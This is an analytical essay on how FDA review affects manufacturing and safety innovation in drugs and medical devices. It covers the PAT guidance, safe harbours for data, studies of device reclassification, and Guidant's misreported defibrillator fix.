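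Hussain's December 2004 slides listed other fears. The regulator might tell a company that traced a fault to its root cause that its process had never been properly validated, or tell one that reduced its variation that its permitted limits were now too wide, which is an example of the ratchet effect. Hussain cited no case of an inspector doing either. Still, Woodcock had acknowledged in 2002 that new technology might reveal existing but "hidden" problems. David Horowitz, the drug centre's head of compliance, replied that it would also help companies find solutions, which would make regulatory action unnecessary, but he did not promise that the regulator would take no action.

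### What the FDA offered in 2004

The guidance addressed several of these fears. A company could install an experimental sensor on a working production line without telling the FDA, provided that it first checked the risk to the product. The agency said it did not intend to inspect the resulting research data except in exceptional situations, and that in routine inspections it would judge the factory by the tests it had already approved. This was a limited safe harbour (a promise not to use information against the company that produced it), and it ended once the company used the data in a filing or to validate its process.

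The FDA also wrote that a company using PAT for one product did not have to use it for others. It trained the reviewers who judge applications together with the inspectors who visit factories, so that a company would deal with one team that understood the technology.

The guidance described three routes for introducing a sensor that was no longer experimental. The company could introduce it under its own quality system, with an inspection before or after. It could file a change and, if necessary, wait for an inspection. Or it could agree on a plan with the agency in advance and then follow whichever of the other two routes the plan allowed. A company that wanted to release tablets based on sensor readings instead of a final laboratory test still needed approval first.

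Under the guidance, a company that doesn't understand its process well may still have to show that a new sensor works by comparing it with the old laboratory test, sample by sample. The FDA admitted that this could be too burdensome and might discourage some new technologies. The guidance also wasn't binding, so in Henry and Ottaviani's terms the agency had announced an easier standard without fully committing to it.

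### How many companies responded

Fewer did than the FDA had hoped. In May 2004, when the guidance was still a draft, Hussain reported several proposals and one approval, and expected several more applications a year later. *PAT Searches for Its Identity*, an article from the following years, counted several approvals, covering both active ingredients and finished drugs, but far fewer than the promised benefits would suggest. Much later, FDA official Stelios Tsinontides called the guidance "foundational" for advanced process control, but RAPS, which reported the remark, added that companies had not widely adopted the tools.

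Some companies adopted factory monitoring systems without waiting for reassurance, so the technology was not the obstacle. FDA's *Process Analytical Technology (PAT) Initiative*, an archived web page, lists talks on such systems that staff from Pfizer and AstraZeneca gave to the agency's Science Board in November 2001. Factories in Germany and Australia were already using PAT to some extent by 2002. In the United States, *Process Analytical Technologies 101* (De Palma, 2004) found that the leading companies were years ahead of FDA's initiative, although the industry as a whole had a long way to go.

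The slow response may mean that the reform was too limited, or that review was never the main obstacle. Approval counts can't show which explanation is right, and they omit sensors that companies ran under their own quality systems. A better test is to look at what else could have held companies back.

### Cost, old plants and weak demand for quality

Money is the obvious possible explanation for low efficiency in drug manufacturing, and the FDA's own staff favored it. The FDA white paper attributes the low efficiency mainly to "self-imposed" constraints. It also repeats a complaint from regulators and factory staff that the industry neglected manufacturing and that companies had no economic motive to improve it. In 2001 and 2002, Woodcock put reluctance to invest in manufacturing first among the causes, then the rush to get a product to market, and regulatory oversight last, as a "possible"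 cause.

A consultants' study for the FDA's Science Board found that companies commonly planned to scrap or rework 5% to 10% of their batches. The white paper cites an estimate that greater efficiency could save as much as $90 billion worldwide. If that estimate is roughly right, some unusual barrier would have to explain why profit-seeking companies did not pursue the savings. But the white paper had no rigorous economic analysis to draw on, and called for one.

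The most useful evidence came much later, when the FDA, with the help of a public-private manufacturing institute, asked 11 companies what changes in regulation would enable them to use innovative manufacturing technology. Redica Systems' *Do FDA Policies Discourage Pharma from Deploying New Technologies?* (2021) paraphrases Jeffrey Baker, a senior FDA official, as saying the companies replied that there was rarely a business case for new manufacturing technology at all. Their answer is more believable than the usual industry statement because the question invited them to blame the agency, although it reached the public through an official who had good reason to welcome it.

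The companies still placed some of the blame on the regulator. They said that new technology put the timetable at risk before launch, and that nobody wanted to be first because the first company might face an overly burdensome filing. Baker said that companies would stick with the old method if the best technology in the world threatened a delay of even a few weeks.

So the business case is weak partly because of the review. Suppose, with invented figures, that a new drug will earn $500 million a year and that better sensors would save $4 million a year. A four-week delay would cost about $38 million, or nearly ten years of savings. Even a one-in-four chance of that delay has an expected cost of almost $10 million. A company that does this calculation will truthfully say that the sensors don't pay, but the review is the reason. Because the savings are so small compared with the drug's earnings,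 a regulator would have to make the extra delay very unlikely before the sensors paid.

Fear of being first seems to explain companies' reluctance to adopt new technology better than their investment in old plants does. That investment should deter a company from refitting a profitable line, but it should matter much less to a company designing a new process. Biosimilars, which are near-copies of existing biological drugs, offer a rough test because their makers have to develop their own processes, often many years after the original. According to Redica Systems' account, Baker saw little difference between the technology used to make biosimilars and the technology used to make the original drugs. The test is imperfect because some biosimilar makers may own old plants, and all of them want to match the original drug closely.

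After launch, a company that sells a drug in many countries also needs regulators in those countries to accept a change. Until they all do, it may have to run separate processes for different markets. The 11 companies called this a huge hurdle, and no FDA policy can remove it. The problem helps to explain why trade groups commenting on the FDA's manufacturing strategy in 2024 asked for more cooperation between regulators (Eglovitch, 2024, *Stakeholders urge greater collaboration to promote innovative manufacturing*).

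Weak demand for quality is harder to dismiss as an explanation. Patients and hospitals can compare the prices of two generic versions of a drug, but they can't see which factory is better run. The FDA's 2019 report on drug shortages concluded that the market does not reward manufacturers for mature quality systems. Under those conditions, a company might leave PAT out even if review were instant and free. Review probably added delay and expense to improvements that many companies had little interest in making, and probably mattered most for drugs already on sale, where the filing was often the largest part of the work of making a small change.

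### Continuous manufacturing and the later programmes

Continuous manufacturing goes further than PAT by removing the stops between stages, so ingredients flow in at one end of the line and tablets come out at the other. The company can't hold and sample material after each stage, so it depends on continuous measurement to detect and divert faulty material.

In 2015 the FDA approved Vertex's cystic fibrosis drug Orkambi, which is made by continuous manufacturing. In 2016 it let Johnson & Johnson's Janssen switch an existing HIV drug, Prezista, from batch to continuous production. Companies tend to wait for others to find out whether a regulator will accept a new method, and these approvals showed that the FDA would accept this one both for a new drug and as a change to an existing one.

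In 2022 Adam Fisher and other FDA staff published an audit of the applications for continuous manufacturing that the agency had received. They found no substantial regulatory barriers, and the applications reached approval sooner than comparable ones for batch production, by three months at the median. If companies avoided the method because they expected a longer review, they were mistaken. But the FDA was evaluating its own work, and the audit covered only a handful of applications, from companies that had chosen to apply and had prepared carefully. It cannot show how a less experienced company would have fared.

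The agency also lets companies discuss a new technology before they file, through its Emerging Technology Program for most drugs and a similar team for vaccines and gene therapies. The FDA has funded more than 60 research projects on advanced manufacturing, according to the National Academies' *Innovations in Pharmaceutical Manufacturing on the Horizon* (2022).

Even with early conversations, the National Academies, which advise the US government on science, were concerned in a report that the drug centre formally evaluated a technology only as part of an individual product's approval. Pink Sheet's *Advanced Manufacturing May Require US FDA To Think Differently About Guidance* quotes them as saying that this "fundamentally constrained" the centre's ability to foster innovation. The maker of a new sensor could not have it evaluated on its own, so it had to find a drug company willing to put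 a product at risk by using it.

A newer scheme, the advanced manufacturing technology designation, partly addresses this. PDA Letter lists its benefits as early engagement with the FDA, streamlined review and the agency's use of its existing knowledge of the technology when it reviews later applications. The last benefit matters most for the fear of going first, because a second company should no longer have to repeat the first one's explanations.

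But the programmes have also caused some uncertainty. In its 2024 comments, the biotechnology trade group BIO asked the FDA to list the benefits of designation and explain how it differed from the older programmes. A society for gene and cell therapy objected that the agency seemed to expect companies to go through one programme before entering the other. Twenty years after the PAT guidance, ISPE, a society of pharmaceutical engineers, still found that economic and regulatory barriers were discouraging new technology around the world. The FDA was still adjusting its rules in January 2025, when it issued draft guidance on testing during production. Pharmaceutical Technology (2025) expects that more flexibility could reduce the number of rejected products because results would arrive sooner.

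### New inactive ingredients

The sensor maker's difficulty also affects companies that make excipients, the inactive ingredients that hold a tablet together, dissolve a drug for injection or help the body absorb it. The FDA does not approve excipients separately. It examines a new one only when a drug company includes it in an application, and judges it for that use.

Regulators have good reason to be careful about excipients, since the poison in Elixir Sulfanilamide was the solvent. But a better excipient can also remove a danger. The original injectable form of the cancer drug paclitaxel contains a castor-oil solvent that can cause severe allergic reactions, and patients take other medicines beforehand to reduce the risk. A later version binds the drug to a human protein instead of using the solvent.

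A drug company that uses a new excipient takes on a risk unrelated to its own drug. If reviewers want more toxicity studies on the ingredient, the whole application is delayed. If they are satisfied, the FDA lists the excipient in its public database of ingredients in approved products, where competitors can see that it has passed. Later users then get much of the information that the first user paid for free of charge. The excipient maker also has to pay for safety studies without knowing whether any drug company will agree to use the ingredient first.

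In a survey of drug formulators that the USP ran around 2020, 84% said that the existing range of excipients had limited drug development, and 28% said that it had led to a project being dropped. The survey is better evidence of demand for new excipients than of why they are scarce. A formulator may lack a suitable excipient because review discourages developers from introducing one or because chemists have not invented one. The respondents would also benefit from an easier approval route.

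In 2021 the FDA started a pilot in which excipient makers could submit a new ingredient for review without a drug application. It planned to take about four proposals over two years. The pilot addressed the right problem, because a drug company could find out what reviewers thought of an ingredient before using it in a product. However, a favourable review was not an approval, and the drug company still had to submit its own application. With so few places, the pilot could test the procedure but could hardly change how many new ingredients reached patients.

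### Genomic data that companies did not have to file

In the early 2000s, researchers gained tools to measure the activity of thousands of genes at once. A drug company could use them to look for early signs of liver damage, or to find patients whose genes put them at special risk. But it was often unclear whether a pattern in the results was a warning sign, and a reviewer who saw one could ask for months of work to find out.

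The FDA's 2005 guidance on such data acknowledged that companies had been reluctant to do genomic testing during the stages of development that the agency oversees, because they were not sure how it would use the results. So in addition to the problem of hidden data, some companies were avoiding tests that might have shown a drug was dangerous for a particular group.

Under the guidance, companies broadly had to file results that they relied on to make their case or to run a trial, and results from measures whose meaning scientists had already established. They could submit more exploratory results voluntarily. A separate group of FDA scientists would read these and discuss them with the company, and the agency promised not to use them in decisions about the drug. From 2006 companies could present exploratory results to the FDA and the European Medicines Agency (EMA) together. If later work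 brought an exploratory result under the filing rules, the company had to file it in the ordinary way.

Companies made a few dozen voluntary submissions in roughly the first five years, and the FDA widened the scheme to other kinds of exploratory data. This is decent evidence that a promise not to use data can lead companies to share some of it, because they had no duty to send anything. But nobody knows how many such studies companies had run, so the submissions are poor evidence of how much they withheld. Companies may also have sent in their more presentable results. They had another reason to take part, since they could teach regulators about a method they hoped to rely on later.

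### Safe harbours for data that could replace animal tests

Drug companies now face a similar choice with laboratory methods that could replace animal tests, such as human liver cells grown on a chip. Suppose a company's animal studies show no harm but its liver chip shows signs of damage. The chip may have detected a danger that the animal studies missed, or it may be wrong. If the company files the result, it risks a delay over a test that nobody fully trusts. If companies withhold such results, regulators never get the comparisons they need to decide whether to trust the test.

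The EMA offers a safe harbour for new test methods. A company can submit results from a new method alongside those from the accepted tests, and the agency uses the new results to evaluate the method, not to decide on the drug. The design closely follows that of the genomic scheme. However, the company must run both sets of tests, so it saves no animals or money in the short run.

American policy has relied more on rewards. In 2022 Congress removed the requirement for animal tests from the drug law. In April 2025 the FDA published a plan to phase out these tests, beginning with monoclonal antibodies, and said that companies with strong safety data from other methods might receive a faster review. In December 2025 it issued draft guidance that proposed reducing or dropping long monkey studies for some of these antibodies.

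Faster review encourages companies to file chip results that show a drug is safe, but it does nothing for a company whose chip shows damage. A safe harbour helps that company by removing the penalty for reporting bad results. A regulator that wants to know how often the new tests indicate harm needs to offer a safe harbour, because otherwise the results it sees will be biased towards favourable ones.

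A safe harbour cannot cover every result, however. American rules require a company running a clinical trial to report laboratory findings that suggest a significant risk to people, whatever method produced them. A regulator could hardly promise to ignore such a finding while volunteers were taking the drug. The safe harbour is therefore least likely to cover the results the company would most like to protect, and the company still has to judge when an odd result from a liver chip suggests a significant risk.

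## Medical devices: approval delays and what happens when review is removed

Most of the evidence from drug manufacturing came from statements by companies and officials. Medical devices allow a better test, because the FDA sorts thousands of device types into classes with very different levels of review, and it sometimes moves a whole type from one class to another. Economists can compare how companies' behavior changed after such a move with how it changed over the same years among makers of similar devices that were not moved.

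### Three classes and two main routes to market

Congress put medical devices under the FDA's control in 1976, after a series of well-publicised failures. Class I is for low-risk products such as tongue depressors. Manufacturers of these products must register their factories, but about 90% of Class I types need no review before sale. Class II is for moderate-risk devices such as hearing aids, and Class III is for the riskiest, such as pacemakers. Rogers (2025), in *Regulating the Innovators*, puts about 41% of device types in Class I, 56% in Class II and 2% in Class III.

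A Class II device normally reaches the market through a 510(k) submission, in which the company shows that the device is substantially equivalent to one already on sale, usually without a clinical trial. A Class III device normally needs premarket approval, which requires reasonable assurance that the device is safe and effective, generally supported by clinical evidence. Since 1997 the FDA has also had to consider the "least burdensome" way of evaluating a device. *Ensuring Patient Safety and Benefit in Use of Medical Devices* explains this as asking for the minimum information that will answer the regulatory question.

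The easier route to market depends on a device's similarity to existing ones. A markedly new device starts in Class III unless the company persuades the FDA to put it in a lower class, and a company that fails to show equivalence has to seek full approval. A safety improvement that makes a device very different from its predecessors could therefore disqualify it from the easier route, although a small improvement should not.

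In a 2010 survey, 204 mostly early-stage device companies reported that dealing with the FDA cost an average of $24 million for a Class II device and $75 million for a Class III device, though they had reason to give high figures.

### Why the first device of its kind waits longer

Stern (2014), in *Essays in the Economics of Health Care*, measured how long the FDA took to approve 847 high-risk devices submitted between 1977 and 2007. The devices fell into 249 product codes, narrow categories of devices with the same technology and use, such as silicone breast implants. Stern compared the first device in each code with the next one submitted after the first was approved. Stern controlled for the medical speciality, the year, the company's experience with the FDA and whether the device qualified for faster review.

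The first device spent 34%, or 7.2 months, longer under review. *Innovation under Regulatory Uncertainty* (2017), the published version of the study, gives the same result. The extra delay fell almost entirely on the first device. When Stern left out the first devices, order of entry made no clear difference to approval time.

Drugs showed the opposite pattern, with the first drug for a disease approved slightly faster than later ones. The FDA's requirements are clearer for drugs, though not more lenient. The law and the agency's rules specify the parts of a drug application, and companies know that they will normally need three phases of trials. Devices are too varied for one set of detailed instructions to suit both pacemakers and breast implants. In one extreme case that Stern describes, Acorn Cardiovascular thought in 2002 that it was close to approval for a device that helps to shrink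 enlarged hearts. The FDA instead recommended a much larger trial, which took three more years and cost $30 million.

A simpler explanation for the delay is that reviewers do not yet understand the technology. Stern tested this explanation on heart devices, because the FDA sometimes gives a new version of a familiar device its own product code. The FDA approved the first implantable defibrillator, which uses electrical pulses to correct dangerous heart rhythms, in 1984. From 1997, some later models received their own codes, including a group with two electrodes in the heart instead of one. Reviewers had known the basic technology for more than a decade by then, so if unfamiliarity caused the delay, the first device in a new code should have been approved about as fast as those that followed.

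The first heart device in a code still took five to seven months longer after Stern allowed for whether the FDA had already approved something with the same function. Being the first device with that function added no measurable delay. But this part of the study covered only eight functions, and the margin of error was about 11 months in either direction, so unfamiliar technology could still cause a substantial delay. A new code also isn't purely administrative, since it usually reflects some real change in design.

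The effect of FDA guidance on approval times gives a better idea of what caused the delays. Between 2008 and 2010, the FDA published guidance on four groups of heart devices, after it had approved several devices in each group. One group was drug-eluting stents, mesh tubes that hold an artery open and release a drug to stop it narrowing again. Companies had submitted five, and the FDA had approved four, before it formally set out its criteria. Average approval times fell in all four groups after the guidance, for example from 15.4 months to 8.8 for drug-eluting stents and from 11.8 to 9.0 for heart valves. Stern puts the average fall at about 40%, or 6.1 months.

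A guidance document specifies which tests companies should run and how to present the results, and it gives reviewers criteria for judging them, but it does not teach reviewers how a device such as a stent works. The FDA and an applicant typically go through at least two rounds of questions and answers before a decision, and a company that knows the questions in advance can answer more of them in its first submission. If that is why approvals became faster, much of the earlier delay came from uncertainty about what the review would require, and the FDA reduced that uncertainty without lowering its standard.

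The evidence for this is suggestive but thin, since only 15 devices in the comparison came after guidance. The FDA may also tend to publish guidance once it is comfortable with a technology, in which case its growing experience could explain part of the improvement. The comparison of approval times before and after guidance has to use later submissions than the main sample, which makes it more exposed to bias from unfinished reviews. Stern ended the main sample with submissions from 2007 because only the fastest of the more recent ones would already have been approved.

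Stern estimates that the delay costs more than 7% of the total cost of bringing a high-risk device to market. The first device has the market to itself for only 3.8 years on average, so losing seven months is a serious setback. Among makers of heart devices, the share of financially constrained companies was 25% to 52% lower for first entrants than for followers. This fits the prediction that unpredictable delay deters small companies most, but large companies may also go first because they have bigger research budgets.

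Stern's data include only devices that the FDA approved, so they leave out any company that gave up during the review or never applied because it expected a long one. Research on Europe's device rules, which the EU tightened in 2017, has also had difficulty measuring deterrence. According to *The European Medical Device Ecosystem*, a 2026 review, the claim that delays under those rules reduce innovation rested until recently on companies' own reports. The review describes a new economic model in which a longer assessment uses up more of a device's patent life. In that model, giving Class III devices three more years of protection would raise development effort aimed at the EU by about 13%. The mechanism is plausible, but the figure is a prediction that depends on the model's assumptions.

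### What companies did when the FDA reduced review

Rogers counts patents as well as submissions, which gives a closer view of the decisions companies make before they file. He studied 12 cases in which the FDA decided on its own initiative to move a type of device from Class III to Class II, so companies could use the 510(k) route instead of seeking full approval. The devices included daily-wear soft contact lenses, spinal fusion implants and digital mammography machines. He also studied changes in 1996 and 1998, when the agency moved many simpler devices, such as hospital beds and ventilator tubing, from Class II to Class I and ended the 510(k) requirement for them.

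Rogers matched each of these device types with two that had similar records over the previous five years but never changed class, and compared what happened next. As a check, he repeated the comparison with devices that treat similar conditions and with devices that the FDA moved much later. He left out moves from Class III to Class II that companies had requested, since a company may ask for a lower class when it already has a product in mind. Companies could hardly have planned around the remaining moves. The change for contact lenses took about ten years, largely because the evidence for it was in manufacturers' confidential files.

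The table gives the results from the matched comparison.

| Outcome for each type of device | Class III to Class II | Class II to Class I |
|---|---|---|
| Patents filed per year | Up 140% | Up about 60%, but not statistically significant |
| New companies filing patents | Up 164% | Up 72% |
| Chance of a safety-focused patent in a given year | No robust change | Roughly doubled |
| Reported hospitalisations | Possible rise | Down 61% to 71% |
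| Reported deaths | Possible rise | Possibly down 40% to 70% |

For devices that moved to Class II, submissions rose from about one to about four a year per device type. Submissions rose by about 850% among companies with little experience of the FDA, compared with about 50% among the most experienced. This supports the idea that part of the burden of review is learning how to get through it.

Submissions also jumped immediately, while patents rose gradually over several years. Companies can't invent and develop a device that quickly, so Rogers suggests that some already had products stalled by the cost of approval, and that others brought over devices already on sale in Europe. The stalled products are the closest thing in either study to omission, but they were whole devices, and there is no sign that they were safer than those already on the market. Neither Stern nor Rogers observes a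 company dropping a particular safety feature. Finding such specific decisions requires looking at individual companies, such as the defibrillator maker Guidant.

To measure safety inventions, Rogers searched patent titles and abstracts for words such as "hazard", "injury" and "unsafe". Only about 2% of patents contained any of these words, so he recorded whether each type of device had at least one such patent in a given year. After moves from Class II to Class I, the chance of having one rose from just under 5% to nearly 9%. Two other ways of identifying safety patents also showed increases, one of about 40% and the other roughly fourfold. For moves from Class III to Class II, the main, keyword-based measure rose but the other two fell.

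Some of the patents describe safety features. One covers a table that holds a newborn during an MRI scan and has a safety barrier and automatic checks for magnetic metal. Another covers medical gas gauges with alarms that warn of dangerous pressure.

Part of the increase may reflect a larger number of patents, since each additional patent is another chance to find one of the words. Companies would still have produced more safety inventions, but not necessarily because they gave safety a higher priority. The patents also do not show how many of the inventions reached patients.

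### Whether patients became safer

Rogers estimates that moving devices from Class II to Class I, which removed a safety review, reduced reported hospitalisations by 61% to 71%. This is a striking result, but it is based on small numbers. Before the change, the average type of device had 0.14 reported hospitalisations a year, or about one every seven years.

In *Comments on “Regulating the Innovators”*, a response to an earlier version of the study, Fiedler pointed out that manufacturers' reports entered the FDA's injury database only in 1996, the year of the first large group of moves to Class I. Rogers estimates an improvement of 1.77 hospitalisations a year, but the original level was only 0.14, so reports cannot have fallen by that much. Reports for the reclassified devices must instead have risen by less than those for the comparison devices while the database was expanding. Fiedler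 also warned that similar trends in the two groups before the change are less reassuring than they look when so few events were on record.

Rogers accepts that the expansion probably exaggerated the early improvement. But he found the same pattern in reports from sources other than manufacturers. For 15 device types that he could link to medical procedures, the improvement also remained when he divided injuries by the number of procedures. Recalls, which are hard for a company to hide, stayed level with those of the comparison devices for about seven years and then dropped to roughly half. These checks make it likely that the devices became safer, but the size of the improvement is uncertain.

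After devices moved from Class III to Class II, reported hospitalisations rose by about three a year per device type in Rogers's preferred comparison, from a starting level of 0.25. An alternative statistical method in his appendix gives a significant rise of similar size against all three comparison groups. Rogers concludes that serious events did not increase, because his results were not consistent across the groups, but these figures are less reassuring than his summary suggests. The risk to each patient may not have changed, since companies had launched many more of these devices and more patients were probably using them. Rogers could not check this because he could link too few of the devices to medical procedures.

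### Liability as a substitute for review

Rogers attributes the safety gains mainly to companies becoming easier to sue. In the 1990s, a company with a 510(k) clearance could often defeat an injured patient's lawsuit by arguing that federal regulation of the device overrode state law. A company whose device moved to Class I no longer faced review but lost this defence, so it had more to gain from preventing injuries. A move from Class III to Class II left the defence in place, which would explain why safety did not clearly improve after those moves.

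The difference between large and small companies supports this explanation. Lawsuits threaten a company with few assets less, because it can go bankrupt instead of paying a large damages award. Rogers found that after moves to Class I, the chance of a safety patent rose by more than 150% among the largest listed companies and by less among smaller ones. Serious injuries from smaller companies' devices also fell less. But the smallest companies had the largest increase in patents overall. If relief from review had been the main reason for the new safety inventions, small companies should also have had the largest increase in safety patents.

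In 2015 the FDA also moved more than 200 types of device from Class II to Class I, but court rulings had already removed the defence for most of them. The number of new companies filing patents nearly doubled within two years. Rogers found no significant change in deaths or hospitalisations, and no meaningful change in recalls for up to eight years.

This is evidence against a large omission effect for simple devices. If 510(k) review had been keeping many useful safety features out of these products, removing it should have made them safer even with no change in liability. The test could miss features that prevent very rare injuries, and Rogers does not report whether safety patents rose after 2015.

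The timing of the earlier changes is a problem for the liability explanation. In *Medtronic v. Lohr* (1996), the Supreme Court weakened the defence for Class II devices generally. Devices that stayed in Class II therefore lost much of their protection at about the same time as those that moved to Class I, which should have narrowed the difference between them. This problem does not affect every comparison, because some of Rogers's comparison devices had always been in Class I and had no defence to lose.

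Even if liability replaces review for some products, it depends on companies being able to pay damages. Rogers suggests requiring companies with few assets to carry insurance. Insurers would then bear the losses, so they could charge more for a dangerous product or insist on precautions.

The FDA also chose devices that were unlikely to cause problems without review. For the 1998 group, its criteria included no reported deaths in recent years and a good understanding of what made the device safe. Fiedler doubts that the results for moves from Class III to Class II apply to other Class III devices, which have very different risks. He also asks why the devices that moved to Class I were originally in a different class from their apparent equivalents.

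Rogers's analysis suggests that relaxing review is riskier for new technology. Types of device that had been around longer tended to have better safety results after moving to a lower class. He estimates that moving a device from Class III to Class II harms safety if the technology is less than about 30 years old and improves it if the technology is older. For moves from Class II to Class I, the threshold is about 63 years. The exact ages deserve little weight, since the first is based on 25 types of device and the second on a weak statistical relationship. But the direction makes sense, because engineers and regulators need time to learn how a product fails. Until they do, a company facing lawsuits may not know which precautions to take.

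### What buyers learn from required testing

Review can also give companies a reason to build a safer product, because it produces evidence that buyers would not otherwise have. *Regulating Innovation with Uncertain Quality* (Grennan and Town, 2015) studies this by comparing coronary stents in the United States and the European Union between 2004 and 2013. The FDA required evidence that a stent was effective as well as safe, which often meant a large randomised trial. In Europe, private organisations certified safety and performance under lighter requirements.

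European doctors had an average of 39 stents to choose from, compared with 11 for American doctors, and stents sold in both markets reached Europe ten months earlier. But European doctors knew less about their stents. Researchers had published a clinical trial for only 20% of the stents available solely in Europe, compared with 85% of those the FDA approved, and the trials of FDA-approved stents were on average 4.7 times as large.

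Some stents were already on sale in Europe while their makers ran the trials that the FDA required. This let Grennan and Town see how European doctors responded to the extra evidence. Use of those stents increased and became steadier as the trials went on, while use of stents without American trials did neither. Doctors appeared to learn almost nothing from ordinary use, probably because nobody systematically recorded which stent each patient received and what happened afterwards.

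Under those conditions, a company with a safer stent would struggle to prove it without a trial, and might be unwilling to pay for one unless its competitors had to too. Drug makers with well-run factories had a similar problem.

Grennan and Town estimate that Europe would have gained most from trials at least six months longer than its rules required, which would have raised the combined benefit to patients, hospitals and manufacturers by 5% to 8%. They could not distinguish the American requirements from the best possible ones. But their calculation takes the stents' invention as given, so it leaves out any that companies never developed because of the cost of testing. Stern and Rogers are mainly concerned with this kind of loss, and including it would make the American rules look less favourable.

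According to Rogers, Carpenter and colleagues argue that approval might attract new companies by giving buyers confidence in unfamiliar products. In Rogers's data, more companies entered when the FDA relaxed its review, so any loss of buyer confidence had less effect on entry than the savings from lighter review. But he studied established types of device, such as contact lenses and hospital beds, which buyers already knew a good deal about. A cardiologist choosing a new stent knows much less about it and is more likely to need evidence from a clinical trial.

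Better tracking of patients after a device is sold could reduce the need to test it beforehand. Grennan and Town calculate that if doctors could learn as much from routine use as from trials, at no extra cost, the total benefit from stents would rise by 19%. This is an upper limit, because hospitals would have to pay for the tracking, and some patients would receive a bad stent before anyone discovered the problem.

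## Safety changes to products already approved: defibrillators, software patches and aircraft

Court files and accident investigations sometimes show what a company decided to do with a particular safety feature, which Stern's and Rogers's statistics do not. Many of these decisions concern products already on sale, because that is when a company discovers a fault, designs a fix and has to work out whether the fix needs the regulator's approval.

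A regulator approves a particular design. If the maker could change it freely afterwards, the approval would soon mean little, but if the maker needed permission for every small change, it would seldom improve the product. The rules therefore let companies make some changes first and report them later, and the company itself usually makes the first judgement about which changes qualify. Owners of American nuclear reactors make a similar judgement.

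For a Class III medical device such as a defibrillator, a company needs the FDA's approval before making a change that affects safety or effectiveness. It can make other changes immediately and mention them in its next annual report. The word "affects" covers improvements as well as damage, so the company may have to wait for approval if its engineer writes that a new part makes the device safer, but can use the part right away if the engineer calls it a minor alteration.

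The rule partly allows for this by letting a company introduce certain changes that enhance safety as soon as it has filed them, without waiting for an answer. These include some manufacturing changes that make a device more reliable. A company can therefore sometimes fix a fault both quickly and openly.

### Guidant's defibrillator

In 2002 Guidant discovered that its Ventak Prizm 2 DR defibrillator could short-circuit when it was supposed to shock the heart, leaving the patient untreated. It changed the device in April and again on 13 November, when it began fitting an insulating sleeve over a tube in the part that generates the pulse. The sleeve seems to have worked. By 2010 nobody had reported this kind of short circuit in a device made after the November change, according to *United States of America v. Guidant LLC* (U.S. District Court for the District of Minnesota, 2010).

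Guidant put the November change in its annual report to the FDA in August 2003. It classed the sleeve as a minor alteration and wrote that "device performance is unaffected by this change." In April 2010 the company pleaded guilty to making a false and misleading report, and admitted that the change had affected safety and effectiveness. It also admitted failing to tell the FDA promptly about instructions it had sent to doctors in 2005. Those instructions were meant to reduce the danger from a similar fault in another defibrillator, the Contak Renewal.

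Judge Donovan Frank at first rejected the plea agreement, partly because it did not put Guidant on probation. In January 2011 he sentenced the company to three years' probation and more than $296 million in fines and forfeiture, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Medical Device Manufacturer Guidant Sentenced for Failure to Report Defibrillator Safety Problems*.

Guidant had fixed its new devices but kept selling the old ones. In 2005 the company commissioned a panel of doctors and other specialists, who examined its records and interviewed its staff. Myerburg, Apostolakis and colleagues (2006) found in *Report of the Independent Panel of Guidant Corporation* that doctors implanted more than 4,000 unfixed Prizm 2 devices in roughly the year after the company corrected the fault. About 1,300 of those came from Guidant's own inventory, and the rest were already with sales staff or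 hospitals.

In March 2005 a 21-year-old student with one of the older devices died while mountain-biking. Guidant told doctors about the fault in May, when *The New York Times* was about to report it. By then the company knew of 25 other failures. An estimated 24,000 people had the model, so the known failure rate was about one in 900. The true rate was probably higher, because doctors do not always suspect the device when a heart patient dies.

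In 2013 Guidant's new owner, Boston Scientific, and its subsidiaries paid $30 million to settle a civil case about the old stock of both the Prizm 2 and the Renewal. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Boston Scientific and Subsidiaries to Pay $30 Million* notes that the claims remained allegations, except for what Guidant had admitted in the criminal case.

### Why Guidant played down the fix

The guilty plea doesn't show why the company described the change as it did. Frank observed that the company's reasons made no difference to the charge. The offence was a misdemeanour, and prosecutors did not have to prove that anyone meant to deceive the FDA.

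Guidant may have wanted to avoid a review of the sleeve, because while it waited for approval of a full application it would have had to stop production or keep making devices with a known fault. But the sleeve was a manufacturing change that made the device more reliable, so Guidant might have been able to file it openly and use it at once. Fear of delay also does not explain why the company kept the fault from doctors or went on shipping old devices after it had the fix.

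Fear of a recall explains all three decisions. The FDA would have learned from an accurate filing why the sleeve was necessary, and would then have asked about every device without one. Guidant would have faced the cost of withdrawing its stock, along with lawsuits from patients who already had the device. Adding an ordinary safety feature carries less of this risk because it does not usually imply that the earlier product was defective.

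The evidence for this motive is stronger for the Renewal. By August 2004 Guidant had stopped shipping that model from the factory, but a company committee recommended selling the devices already in the field, which numbered fewer than 400. Myerburg and colleagues quote a committee record from January 2005 that discusses waiting for better statistics before withdrawing any. According to the record, doctors would have implanted most of the old devices by the time the danger was certain, making a recall before implantation "moot".

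Prosecutors also said that Guidant had a strategy for reducing the danger from the Renewal without raising concerns at the FDA. According to the U.S. Department of Justice, the company falsely told the agency that proposed changes to the device were meant to improve manufacturing, not to address flaws that threatened patients. This shows a company disguising a safety fix to keep a regulator from asking questions, but it does not show whether Guidant was more worried about the review of the fix or about what the FDA would do with the answers. The events took place a year or more after the Prizm 2 report.

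Shareholders who sued Guidant claimed it had another motive, that it wanted to protect Johnson & Johnson's $25.4 billion offer for the company. The New York Times' *New Report of Problems at Guidant* (2022) reports the claim and Guidant's denial that financial factors played any part. The offer came in December 2004, so it might help explain the silence in early 2005 but cannot explain the annual report of August 2003.

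Guidant said that a warning would have led patients to have their devices replaced unnecessarily. This is a serious argument for devices already implanted, because replacement surgery has its own dangers, but it doesn't justify implanting an old device from a hospital shelf when a fixed one is available. Kensik (2006) reports that in January 2005 Guidant staff drafted a letter telling doctors about an electrical flaw in two models, but the company never sent it.

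Myerburg and colleagues offer a more innocent explanation for the wording of the 2003 report. Guidant's engineers expected a few failures in any product, and saw a change that reduced an already low failure rate as "continuous improvement" rather than the correction of a defect. The company had closed its investigation of the Prizm 2 fault in April 2003, four months before the report, and its chief medical officer did not know about the problem while the responsible committees were discussing it. The person who wrote that performance was unaffected may have believed it. However, Guidant had commissioned the panel, which did not independently check whether the company had given it every relevant document.

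Guidant had been reporting individual malfunctions to the FDA, as the rules required. But a report that one defibrillator has failed is much less informative than a report that the company has found the cause and redesigned the part. Myerburg and colleagues concluded that the malfunction reporting system was not an effective way to monitor devices. Guidant went undetected for nearly three years, as it would have expected if it thought its chance of detection was low.

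This is a well-documented case of silent adoption. Guidant added the sleeve, so patients who received the newer devices had its protection. Patients who received or already had the older devices were worse off, because an accurate filing would probably have led to a recall or a warning much sooner.

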